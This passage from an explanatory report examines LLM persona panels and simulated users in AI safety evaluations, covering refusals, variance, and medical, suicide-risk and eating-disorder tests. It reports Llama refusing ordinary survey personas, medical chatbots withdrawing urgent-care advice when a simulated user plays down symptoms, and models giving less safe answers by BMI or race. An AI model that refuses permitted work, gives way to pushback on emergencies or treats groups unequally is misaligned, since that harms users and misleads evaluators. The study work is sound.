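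Testing several models reduces the risk of relying on one model's peculiarities, but models can share the same error. *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2025) gave five models from OpenAI and Meta the profiles of 627 invented women and a questionnaire about the stigma of having an abortion. In the study that validated the questionnaire, Black women worried less about being judged than White women did, but four of the five models produced answers showing more worry for Black personas than for White ones. All five also portrayed women with only a high school education as more isolated than those with some college, when the real difference went the other way.

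Removing the phrase "thoughtful, emotionally aware" from the persona prompt's description of each woman also left the main patterns in place, though it changed the size of some effects. The human benchmark is one older sample from US clinics, so the true differences may have changed since. Even so, an evaluator who relied on agreement across models and prompts would have been falsely confident in these results.

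### Refusals and missing answers

Persona panels also misrepresent human nonresponse. GPT-4o-mini never answered "don't know" about zoning, although some people did, and a model may refuse to answer for a persona whose human counterpart would have answered.

Missing answers do little harm if they are unrelated to what the answers would have been. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models left between 14% and 35% of a generated survey blank. They probably lost track or ran out of room in a long questionnaire, so the gaps were effectively random.

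Sharma and colleagues ran each of the 627 personas three times, and Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, 2024) refused at least once for 107 of them.

| Persona | Refused at least once |
|---|---|
| Aged 15 to 18 | 60% |
| Aged 19 to 24 | 7% |
| Less than a high school education | 61% |
| Some college | 4% |
| Very religious | 43% |
| Somewhat religious | 8% |
| Black | 18% |
| White | 8% |

An evaluator who dropped the refusals would lose mostly personas of young, religious and less educated women. Repeating the questions recovered most of these personas, since the model refused only 17 of them all three times. The other models tested never refused, so whose answers go missing can also depend on the model.

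Safety training teaches models to decline harmful material, so in a harm evaluation the missing ratings are likely to be mostly for the worst items and for personas whose traits trigger a refusal. In the abortion study, Llama's stated reasons for refusing included that the topic was unacceptable, that the answer options were stigmatising and that the persona was a minor. A refusal because the persona is a minor does not show how harmful that persona would find the content, so counting every refusal as an "unsafe" rating would also be wrong.

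When some runs end in refusal, an evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest results that the missing answers allow. Suppose that of 100 personas asked to rate a reply, 35 call it unsafe, 35 call it safe and 30 give no rating because the model refuses. Dropping the refusals gives an "unsafe" rate of 50%, but the rate for the full panel could be anything from 35%, if all the missing ratings were "safe", to 65%, if they were all "unsafe".

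Refusals can be hard to detect. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models what to do in situations involving Americans or North Koreans with various mental health histories. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The researchers' original search for phrases such as "I can't" missed 20 of these refusals, all about North Koreans, because the replies used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Missing them would have cut the ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the scores, and separately counting replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

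### How to measure and report the variation

An evaluator can build these checks into a persona panel from the start. The procedure below adapts Cummins's advice to researchers and adds the checks on refusals and dates.

1. Before running anything, write down the figure to be estimated, the human benchmark and the largest acceptable error.
2. List the choices that a sensible evaluator could make differently, such as the model, the role format, the order of the traits, the order of the answer options and the temperature. Cross the main ones, and include the unconditioned model.
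3. Run every combination at least twice, and record the exact model version, settings and date.
4. Count refusals, unusable answers and "unsure" ratings by group and by item before removing anything, and calculate the lowest and highest possible results.
5. Report the results of all the combinations, sorted from lowest to highest. Researchers call this a specification curve.
6. If the aim is to pick the best combination, choose it with one part of the human data and test it on the rest.
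7. Repeat a fixed set of items whenever the model changes, and at regular intervals even if the provider has announced no change.

The fifth step also gives a better margin of error. Suppose an evaluator tries three models and four prompts on group C, with thousands of answers for each combination.

| Rate of "unsafe" | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
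| Model 1 | 38% | 42% | 46% | 42% | 42% |
| Model 2 | 44% | 50% | 52% | 46% | 48% |
| Model 3 | 32% | 34% | 40% | 38% | 36% |

The variance of a result from one randomly chosen combination is roughly

total variance = variance between models + variance between prompts + leftover variance

The leftover part includes random variation between runs and any tendency of a prompt to work differently on different models. In a standard analysis of variance, the three parts are about 35, 10 and 3 squared percentage points, for a total of 48. The square root gives a standard error of about 7 points. A report based on one combination should therefore give a margin of error of about 14 points, rather than the 1 point calculated from the number of answers alone. Most of the variance comes from the choice of model, so trying a fourth model would be more useful than a fifth prompt. With only three models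 the estimate is rough, and the evaluator should publish the whole table beside it.

All 12 results are below the true rate of 60%, so the evaluator still needs human raters to discover the error, and enough of them to choose between combinations. Cummins used half of the 85 people to pick the best of the 252 set-ups. The chosen set-up's error on the correlation between the two scales was 0.003 for that half and 0.381 for the other half. In the other test, with 500 people, the best set-up's match with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

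## Whether simulated users can replace real users in conversation tests

The personas in earlier sections answered fixed questions. In a conversation test, a persona-prompted model writes the user's side of a chat, and each message depends on what the system under test has just replied. A typical test has three steps:

1. The evaluator gives a model a persona and a situation, such as a parent whose child has an ear infection.
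2. This simulated user and the system under test exchange messages until one of them ends the conversation or they reach a limit, often 10 to 30 turns.
3. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores the system's replies against written criteria.

Evaluators can check the judge by asking experts to score some of the same conversations. Checking the simulated user is harder, because it requires conversations with real people.

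### What a simulated user has to get right

A simulated rater only needs to give the right opinion, but a simulated user has to make the requests real users make, write as they do, disclose what they would and give up when they would. A mismatch in any of these can change the test result. For example, a chatbot might respond well to a direct statement of suicidal thoughts but miss a vague remark about being a burden, and a user who leaves after two unhelpful replies never sees a dangerous fifth reply.

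*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an AI agent to change an order or a flight. It scored how closely simulators matched people on each habit, such as using polite words, by doubling the smaller of the two figures and dividing by their sum. If people were polite in 20% of messages and a simulator in 40%, the score would be 67 out of 100. The table shows the scores for the closest simulator overall, DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025), next to those for one group of people compared with another.

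| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| How they write | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much they disclose at a time | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| How they seek clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| How they react to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| How often the agent succeeds with them | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| How they rate the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tried something else instead of objecting. They also rated the agent too generously. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and small models trained to imitate users did worse than most general-purpose models.

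DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to the human ceiling on how often the agent succeeded, even though it wrote so differently from people. A simulator can therefore be good enough for one measurement and poor for another. The study can't show whether simulators ask for the right things, because the researchers told both the people and the models what to request.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

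A simulated user can reveal a failure without representing any real group of users. If a chatbot tells a pregnant woman that bleeding is nothing to worry about, and does so again when the evaluator reruns the conversation, the fault is real whether a patient, an engineer or a model wrote her messages. The evaluator should still check that a real person could plausibly write them, because a failure that only a bizarre message can trigger is less urgent.

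A failure rate is a claim about a population, so it depends on how often real users have each kind of conversation:

failure rate = Σ (share of conversations of one kind) × (failure rate in that kind)

Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 40% of conversations in which the user plays down their symptoms, and in 2% of all others. If 5% of real users play down their symptoms, the overall failure rate is 3.9%. An evaluator will measure 21% if half the simulated users play down their symptoms, and 2% if none do.

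If 300 independent conversations with simulated users produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, but only for users who behave like the simulated ones. Running more conversations with the same personas doesn't remove this limitation.

### Emergency advice that chatbots withdrew

The clearest success for simulated users was finding a failure in medical chatbots. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three chatbots on WhatsApp. One supports people dealing with children's hearing problems in South Africa, another coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and the third screens people in India for a breathing rehabilitation programme.

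Local experts based the personas on samples of real conversations and reviewed the simulated conversations until they looked representative. One persona is a Kenyan woman who can't afford the brown rice and oats that the chatbot recommends. She writes short messages that mix Swahili and English, and she may stop replying if the chatbot repeats the advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) wrote each user's messages based on a persona and a situation. Because simulated users are too cooperative by default, the team instructed some of them to resist advice or play down their symptoms.

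The chatbots often recognised an emergency and then changed their advice when the user downplayed it. A simulated user who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the chatbot correctly told her to seek urgent care. She replied that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot then told her this could be normal, although she had given it no medical reason to change its advice. Chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a Google model trained for medicine, all failed in this way.

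In the Kenyan tests, the advice initially held in only two of the nine scenarios in which users played down their symptoms. After the team changed the prompts and the surrounding software, it held in all nine. Some of the faults were in the software, where a "thanks" could end the session while an emergency was unresolved.

These numbers don't estimate how often real patients receive dangerous advice. The team chose the scenarios to provoke failures and added new ones between rounds, so scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are longer and more varied, and they recommend continued monitoring after release. The lead authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the simulation system, which is a reason for caution about how well the personas cover real patients. Their affiliation matters less for the failures themselves,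 which anyone can see in the published exchanges.

### Simulated customers compared with real ones

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users give accurate success rates. It used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, such as exchanging a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, with GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) as the agent throughout. A task counted as a success only if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gave the customer all the information the task required.

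To set the difficulty levels, GPT-4o also played the customer, without a persona, and attempted each task five times. The researchers chose three tasks for each possible success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and each person attempted four tasks. The calibration error is the average gap between the human and simulated success rates:

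calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level.

For US participants, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. Simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded with 30.8% of people. It overestimated success on tasks where the agent's success rate was 60% with simulated users but 39.0% with people. These errors largely cancelled out in the overall success rate, which was 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated users.

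Part of the 15.1 points probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row and being placed at the 0% level. New simulated runs would probably give less extreme results, closer to the human ones. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the difficulty levels from an average over many simulators. On their wider set of tasks, GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people.

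The differences between groups of people are more informative, because every group is compared with the same simulated results.

| Participants | Age | Calibration error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, White, Standard American English | 18–34 | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| | 35–54 | 11.3 | 52.2% |
| | 55+ | 14.5 | 52.1% |
| US, Black, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| | 35–54 | 21.6 | 39.9% |
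| | 55+ | 20.5 | 33.4% |
| India | 18–34 | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 17.6 | 43.7% |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration errors were 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. The gap in success rates remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It widened with age, to almost 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. All the SAE speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race.

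Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration errors for individual groups are also imprecise. With 40 people making four attempts each, there are about 27 attempts per difficulty level, and chance alone would produce a calibration error of around 7 points.

Failures with simulated users also appeared to have different causes. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with real users. Real users more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A company that tested only with simulated users might therefore fix the agent's own mistakes but overlook that it can't help confused users.

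Adding a simple persona had mixed effects. When the researchers gave the simulated user an Indian name and said it lived in Mumbai, the calibration error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. Equivalent personas raised the error by 8.6 points for Kenya and made almost no difference for Nigeria. The model simulating the user also affected the results. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both Anthropic, 2025).

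All these figures measure task success, such as whether a customer receives the right skateboard, not the harms safety evaluators look for. A simulator that misjudges success by 15 points could misjudge the rate of dangerous advice by more or less. The study also shows that a simulator's error can differ between groups of users, so a safety evaluator would need to check separately whether this happens when measuring harm.

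### Ten personas for suicide risk

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, has had more human checking than most safety evaluations that use simulated users. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with ten adult personas written by clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company. The personas range from no suicide risk to immediate risk, and some disclose their thoughts openly while others hint at them. A judge model scores whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it, directs the user to human help, responds supportively and respects the limits of AI.

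In an early check, clinicians rated the simulated users' realism at an average of 4.1 out of 5, but the judge model rated the chatbots more leniently than the clinicians did. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, later check with a revised scoring guide. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 played each persona with three chatbots, in 90 conversations overall. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation.

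Agreement was 0.77 between clinicians and 0.81 between the judge model and the clinicians' consensus, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the clinicians gave mixed ratings for the simulated users' realism and for how well the conversations reflected the intended levels of risk and disclosure. These results are strong evidence that the judge scores conversations much as a clinician would, but much weaker evidence that people in crisis would have had those conversations.

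Even the clinicians' realism ratings are hard to interpret. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, point out that clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually more direct with chatbots. There is no agreed standard of realism. Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team told later ones to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful, and many left in apparent frustration. This makes the conversations more varied, but the team would need records of real conversations to know whether the simulated users leave when real users would.

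The 2026 version has 100 personas, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk. The team assigned the personas' other traits at random and independently of one another. This is a sensible way to cover many situations, but people at risk make up a far smaller share of real chatbot users, and their traits are not independent. A chatbot that responds dangerously in 10% of these conversations would therefore not necessarily do so with 10% of real users at risk.

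The developers list other limits. The test is in English, and its personas mainly reflect people in the United States. The developers left out race because they feared the model would play a stereotype, so the test can't show whether simulated users of different races receive different care. The personas are also public and fixed, so a chatbot developer could train a model to do well with them.

### What 8.3 billion personas can represent

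In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) aim to cover more kinds of people. Their system has 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, and describes them with up to 1,290 traits. A program generated most of the records by choosing one trait at a time, with probabilities that depend on the traits already chosen. For example, a persona's age affects its likely level of education.

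The researchers released about a million records. Around 600,000 draw on information about real people, but more than half of those come from Wikipedia biographies, whose subjects are not typical chatbot users. The researchers chose the other 400,000 so that the full release would roughly match world figures for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. Matching those four traits doesn't ensure that combinations of the other traits are realistic.

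In 400 short tests, Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026) followed its assigned habits 91.5% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.8 also acting as the judge. The habits included using jargon, telling stories and being rude. This measures whether the model follows instructions, not whether a person with those traits would behave that way. The result also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 2026) was not long-winded in any of the 20 tests that required it.

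The choice of model had a much larger effect in a test of a product page. With identical personas, the share that chose a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9% across Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. That range is too wide to set a sales target from, even with many more personas.

Li and colleagues recommend their large persona collection for screening products before release, stress testing and comparing versions, but they want human studies before anyone applies the results to real populations. They state that a group of their personas is "not a probability sample of a real population". They also say they have not shown that personas withhold information, push back or give up as people do. They warn against using the same model as both the user and the system under test, since it may accept its own answers too readily.

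### Changing the user's profile to detect unequal treatment

An evaluator can detect unequal treatment without a simulated user by asking the same question with different user profiles. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safer for Whom?* with 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum. They asked each question with no biography and with each of 16 short user biographies that varied in race, gender and body mass index. Many of the biographies mentioned an eating disorder.

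The answers came from three 2026 models, Gemma 4 31B (Google), GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) and Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba). A Claude model rated each answer's risk of seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered eating or helping someone hide symptoms. For each kind, an answer got two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. Its safety score was its share of the 14 available points.

All three models gave safer answers to users with a low BMI than to users with a high one. The gap was about 15 percentage points for Gemma and GLM and 25 for Qwen. Women received safer answers than men, and White users received safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally below five points. The pattern fits a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women, and could leave at-risk people who don't fit that stereotype with less protection.

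The questions in this study came from real people, and no model had to imitate a user. But the size of the gap depends on which questions and biographies the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of the gap among all chatbot users.

The judge is a more serious concern because it was also given the biographies. If it shared the stereotype, it could have graded the same advice differently for different users. A clinician checked the answers to 30 questions and agreed well with the judge (0.77), but all of those answers came from the condition without biographies. Having clinicians grade some matched pairs would test whether the judge contributed to the gap.

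The researchers limited the study to single replies because their simulated users had steered pilot conversations away from the original question. The results therefore don't show whether the gaps would grow or shrink as a conversation continued.

### Personas defined by ways of speaking

Most persona prompts describe who a user is and leave the model to guess how that person writes. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) propose specifying how the user writes directly in the prompt. They draw on sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between people and situations. Sociolinguists treat a persona as emerging from repeated choices about how to speak.

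The conventional prompt for an anxious customer describes someone "hesitant" and apologetic who seeks reassurance. The sociolinguistic version also gives a background and an emotional state, but it sets levels for observable habits. The anxious customer hedges often, asks many questions, uses many polite phrases and writes messages of medium length. Other settings cover filler words, capital letters, internet abbreviations and positive or negative emotion. The prompt also lists the usual assistant habits that the model should avoid.

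The researchers tested eight personas with five customer-service agents and ten models, in 4,103 conversations. They first compared short sequences of letters to measure how often two conversations by the same persona were more alike than two by different personas, where 0.5 is chance. They then ranked the personas on each habit, once according to the prompts and once according to the conversations, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

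| Model | Telling personas apart: description | Telling personas apart: speaking habits | Following the specified order: description | Following the specified order: speaking habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The new format improved both scores for six of the ten models but made almost no difference to the Gemini and Gemma models. Some improvement in the second score is unsurprising, since the new prompts specify the habits it counts. The first score is a fairer test because it doesn't count those habits separately, and it improved less.

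More distinct personas weren't necessarily more natural. Models often met a target for politeness by repeating "Thank you so much!", and a target for hesitation by starting sentences with "um". A sociolinguist set the target levels by hand, and the pilot did not compare the simulated customers with real ones. The pilot shows that evaluators can control how some models write, but it doesn't show which settings would represent a population.

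The customer-service tests by Seshadri and colleagues suggest that one setting won't suit every group. Their simulated users used polite words in 39% of messages, about twice as often as people did. Telling the model to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 points for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Evaluators could instead measure each group's habits in real conversations, including how much they vary within the group, and base the settings on those measurements. They would then need to test the simulated users on conversations not used to choose the settings.

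## Whether more information about each person helps

Extra information makes a persona more accurate when it comes from the real person and is relevant to the question, but details generated by a model can make it less accurate. Evaluators therefore have to get the most useful information from the people a persona panel is supposed to replace.

Demographic labels are the easiest information to get, because an evaluator can take them from a census table without contacting anyone, but they predict little about how a person rates harm. The richer alternatives are a biography written by a model, measurements of the person's values, past survey answers and a long interview.

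### Biographies written by a model

Writing a biography with a model takes only computing time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas to test whether such biographies help. They drew realistic combinations of age, sex, race and state from census data, then had six open models add increasing amounts of detail.

| Type of persona | What the model added |
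|---|---|
| Census traits | Nothing |
| Objective table | Facts such as education, income and occupation |
| Subjective table | Also political affiliation, leisure preferences and similar traits |
| Free description | A portrait in the model's own words |

More detailed personas made simulated elections less accurate. When Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, 2024) wrote personas and then voted as them in the 2024 US presidential election, personas with only census traits came closest to the real result. With free-form descriptions, the Democratic candidate won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted toward the Democratic candidate, although the models had probably seen those results in training. The shift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another answered, and prompts that asked for neutrality made no substantial difference.

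Li and colleagues found, across more than 500 questions, that bias grew with the amount of model-written detail in the personas. They had no human answers for comparison on some everyday topics, but personas with more invented detail were clearly keener on expensive green cars, humanities degrees and the film *La La Land*. The biographies were unusually cheerful, with frequent mentions of love, pride, family and community and few of hardship.

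The original silicon-sampling method avoided this problem by copying backgrounds from real survey participants, which kept the mix of people right. When a model writes the biographies instead, the mix depends on the model, and the problem returns. Suppose 40% of a state's voters are Democrats, 60% are Republicans, and 95% of each group vote for their own party. The Democratic candidate gets 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 41%. If the model makes 65% of the personas Democrats, the candidate gets 63.5%, even though the personas in each party vote as its real members do.

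A panel of contented, community-minded personas seems a poor choice for judging how a chatbot treats people in trouble, though Li and colleagues did not test harm ratings.

### A few relevant traits

A longer persona can also fail because the extra traits are unrelated to the question. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* cites an experiment in which irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, lowered models' scores by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with objectively correct answers.

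Its own experiments compare six ways of choosing five traits for a persona. They use 20 questions from each of four social surveys from the United States and Germany, and six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The best results came from the simplest method, which picked the five survey variables that correlated most strongly with people's answers to the target question. Asking the models which traits mattered worked less well, and their choices varied between runs. Llama 3.3 70B was the most consistent, but even the trait it chose most often came up in only 58% of runs on average.

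Personas improved the match with the population's distribution of answers however the researchers chose the traits, and they worked best on the questions that divided people most. That last pattern may not hold for safety evaluations, because two earlier studies of annotation tasks, which are closer to harm rating, suggested that personas work better when raters agree.

The best-performing method also needs human answers to the target question, or a similar one, to calculate the correlations. For harm ratings, the best predictors may well be attitudes that censuses do not record, such as views on free speech.

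### Measured values

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas by turning real World Values Survey participants' answers to a set of value questions into short descriptions. These questions place people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. Twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then answered other questions from the same survey.

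The test covered the United Kingdom and nine countries with much more extreme positions on the two scales, such as Ghana, Japan and Sweden. For most combinations of model and country, value personas produced a simulated average closer to the country's real one than demographic personas or a prompt that named only the country. The improvement was largest in countries poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana. Written descriptions of a person's values worked much better than a list of their raw answers.

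The information is already available for countries that the survey covers. For other countries, an evaluator would have to ask a sample of real people the value questions. The sample might not need to be large, because accuracy improved quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off.

The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature would also pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so Abels and colleagues adjust the probabilities in a way that keeps the average fixed:

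new probability of option k ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(β × rₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's original probability for option k, rₖ is that option's number on the scale, and T is the temperature. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. The method finds the β that restores the original average. The researchers chose T using human answers to the other questions, and the spread then came much closer to the human spread.

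This correction can't help with a question that has only two options. If the options are "safe" and "unsafe", the average determines the share of each answer, so keeping the average fixed leaves both shares unchanged. On longer scales, the correction preserves the average even when that average is wrong.

Abels and colleagues tested only country averages and took both the value questions and the target questions from the same well-known survey. Models may have learned less about how values relate to judgments of chatbot replies.

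### Past answers

A person's earlier survey answers are more specific than a summary of their values, but someone has to collect them. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel that has surveyed the same households for years. They built personas from what people reported before 2023 and tested them against the same people's later answers, with 500 people in each of two tasks.

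The simplest personas contained 34 background facts, such as age, income and household type. Others added a summary of the person's past answers, and the fullest also included the past answers closest in meaning to each new question. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 on the panel's recurring questions.

| Information in the prompt | Exact matches with the person | Distance from the human distribution (0 is identical) | Recovery of groups of similar people (1 is perfect) |
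|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 | 0.011 |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 | 0.000 |
| Facts and summary | 52.1% | 0.338 | 0.000 |
| Facts, summary and relevant answers | 53.1% | 0.306 | 0.000 |

The fullest personas cut the distance from the human distribution by 42%, but they matched only five more individual answers in every hundred. This is probably partly because the unconditioned model gives similar answers every time, which makes its distribution far too narrow. Varying the personas widens the distribution, even when the wrong personas give the less common answers.

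For the last column, Jia and colleagues grouped the real people by how similar their answers were, did the same with the personas, and checked whether the groups matched. The personas failed to reproduce the real people's grouping. With GPT-5.4, the groups matched no better than chance, and the best score from any model was 0.133, from Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025).

The information in the persona mattered more than the choice of model, though Gemini 3 Flash gave slightly better results than GPT-5.4. The distributions were closest to the human ones on family, politics and religion, and furthest from them on personality, leisure and social life. Accuracy was similar across genders, age groups and household types, but much lower for questions that divided people and for people who gave unusual answers.

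### A two-hour interview

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed personas so far. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

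The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) to simulate each person. The table shows how often the model's answers to General Social Survey questions matched the person's. The survey-based personas left out the answers the model had to predict.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
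| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic personas were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview closed half of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeat their own answers, and using the interview and surveys together closed two thirds of it.

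Richer information also reduced several of the errors described in earlier sections. The standard deviation of the answers rose from 70% of the human level with demographic personas to 87% with the combined ones. The average correlation between questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 in people. The share of variation explained by the first principal component fell from 43% to 24%, compared with 14% in people. The combined personas' answers were still too uniform and too consistent, but the gaps from the human figures were less than half as large as before.

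The gains did not extend to behaviour. In the economic games, the combined personas had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic personas and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake, and may be no better a guide to how they would talk to a chatbot.

Much of the benefit may be available with less information about each person. When the researchers kept a random fifth of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They collected the data before the company existed but made the latest revisions to the paper after it was founded.

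### Why another test of digital twins looked much worse

Pew's and Verasight's digital twins did poorly, and the largest test of individual predictions was also discouraging. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Each person spent about two and a half hours answering. Its creators reported that their twins predicted answers withheld from them with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of people's accuracy in repeating their own answers.

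In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, 2025) answered as each person's digital twin. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
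| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None (unconditioned model) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers per person made almost no difference to accuracy, though they helped the model tell people apart. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- **Too little individuality:** The twins' answers were closer to the unconditioned model's than to their own person's.
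- **Stereotyping:** They were closer still to the answers of personas that had only demographic traits.
- **Unequal accuracy:** The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- **Ideological bias:** They were more trusting of people and of technology. For instance, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
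- **Excessive rationality:** They knew facts that people didn't know and avoided mistakes that people made.

The last two could distort safety evaluations directly. A panel that is too comfortable with technology may overlook objections to an AI product, and a twin that recognises a false medical claim can't show which users would believe it.

Both sets of results can be true, partly because they are based on different scores. Random answers can reach 63% on the same kind of accuracy measure, so 72% is less impressive than it sounds. Peng and colleagues also point out that the original interview study correlated each person's answers with the simulation's across questions, whereas their own correlations compared people on the same question.

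| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ana's twin and Ben's twin | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Each twin's answers correlate perfectly with its person's across the three questions. But the two twins give identical answers, so they provide no information about how Ana and Ben differ.

Scoring doesn't explain everything, because the interview-based personas were clearly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Park and colleagues also repeated some of Peng and colleagues' tests. Their demographic personas agreed with the unconditioned model 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Personas given interviews and surveys instead agreed more often with the real person (73%) than with the unconditioned model (64%).

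The remaining difference probably depends on how closely the information matches the questions. Park and colleagues predicted social attitudes from other social attitudes and from interviews on similar subjects. They estimated that an interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The information behind Peng and colleagues' twins came mostly from questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences, while the new studies covered subjects such as privacy and luxury goods. The economic games fit this explanation, since the interviews contained little about how people would play and did not help predict it.

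The studies also used different models, but a newer model alone doesn't seem to be enough. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results overall than with GPT-4.1.

### Training a model on people's answers

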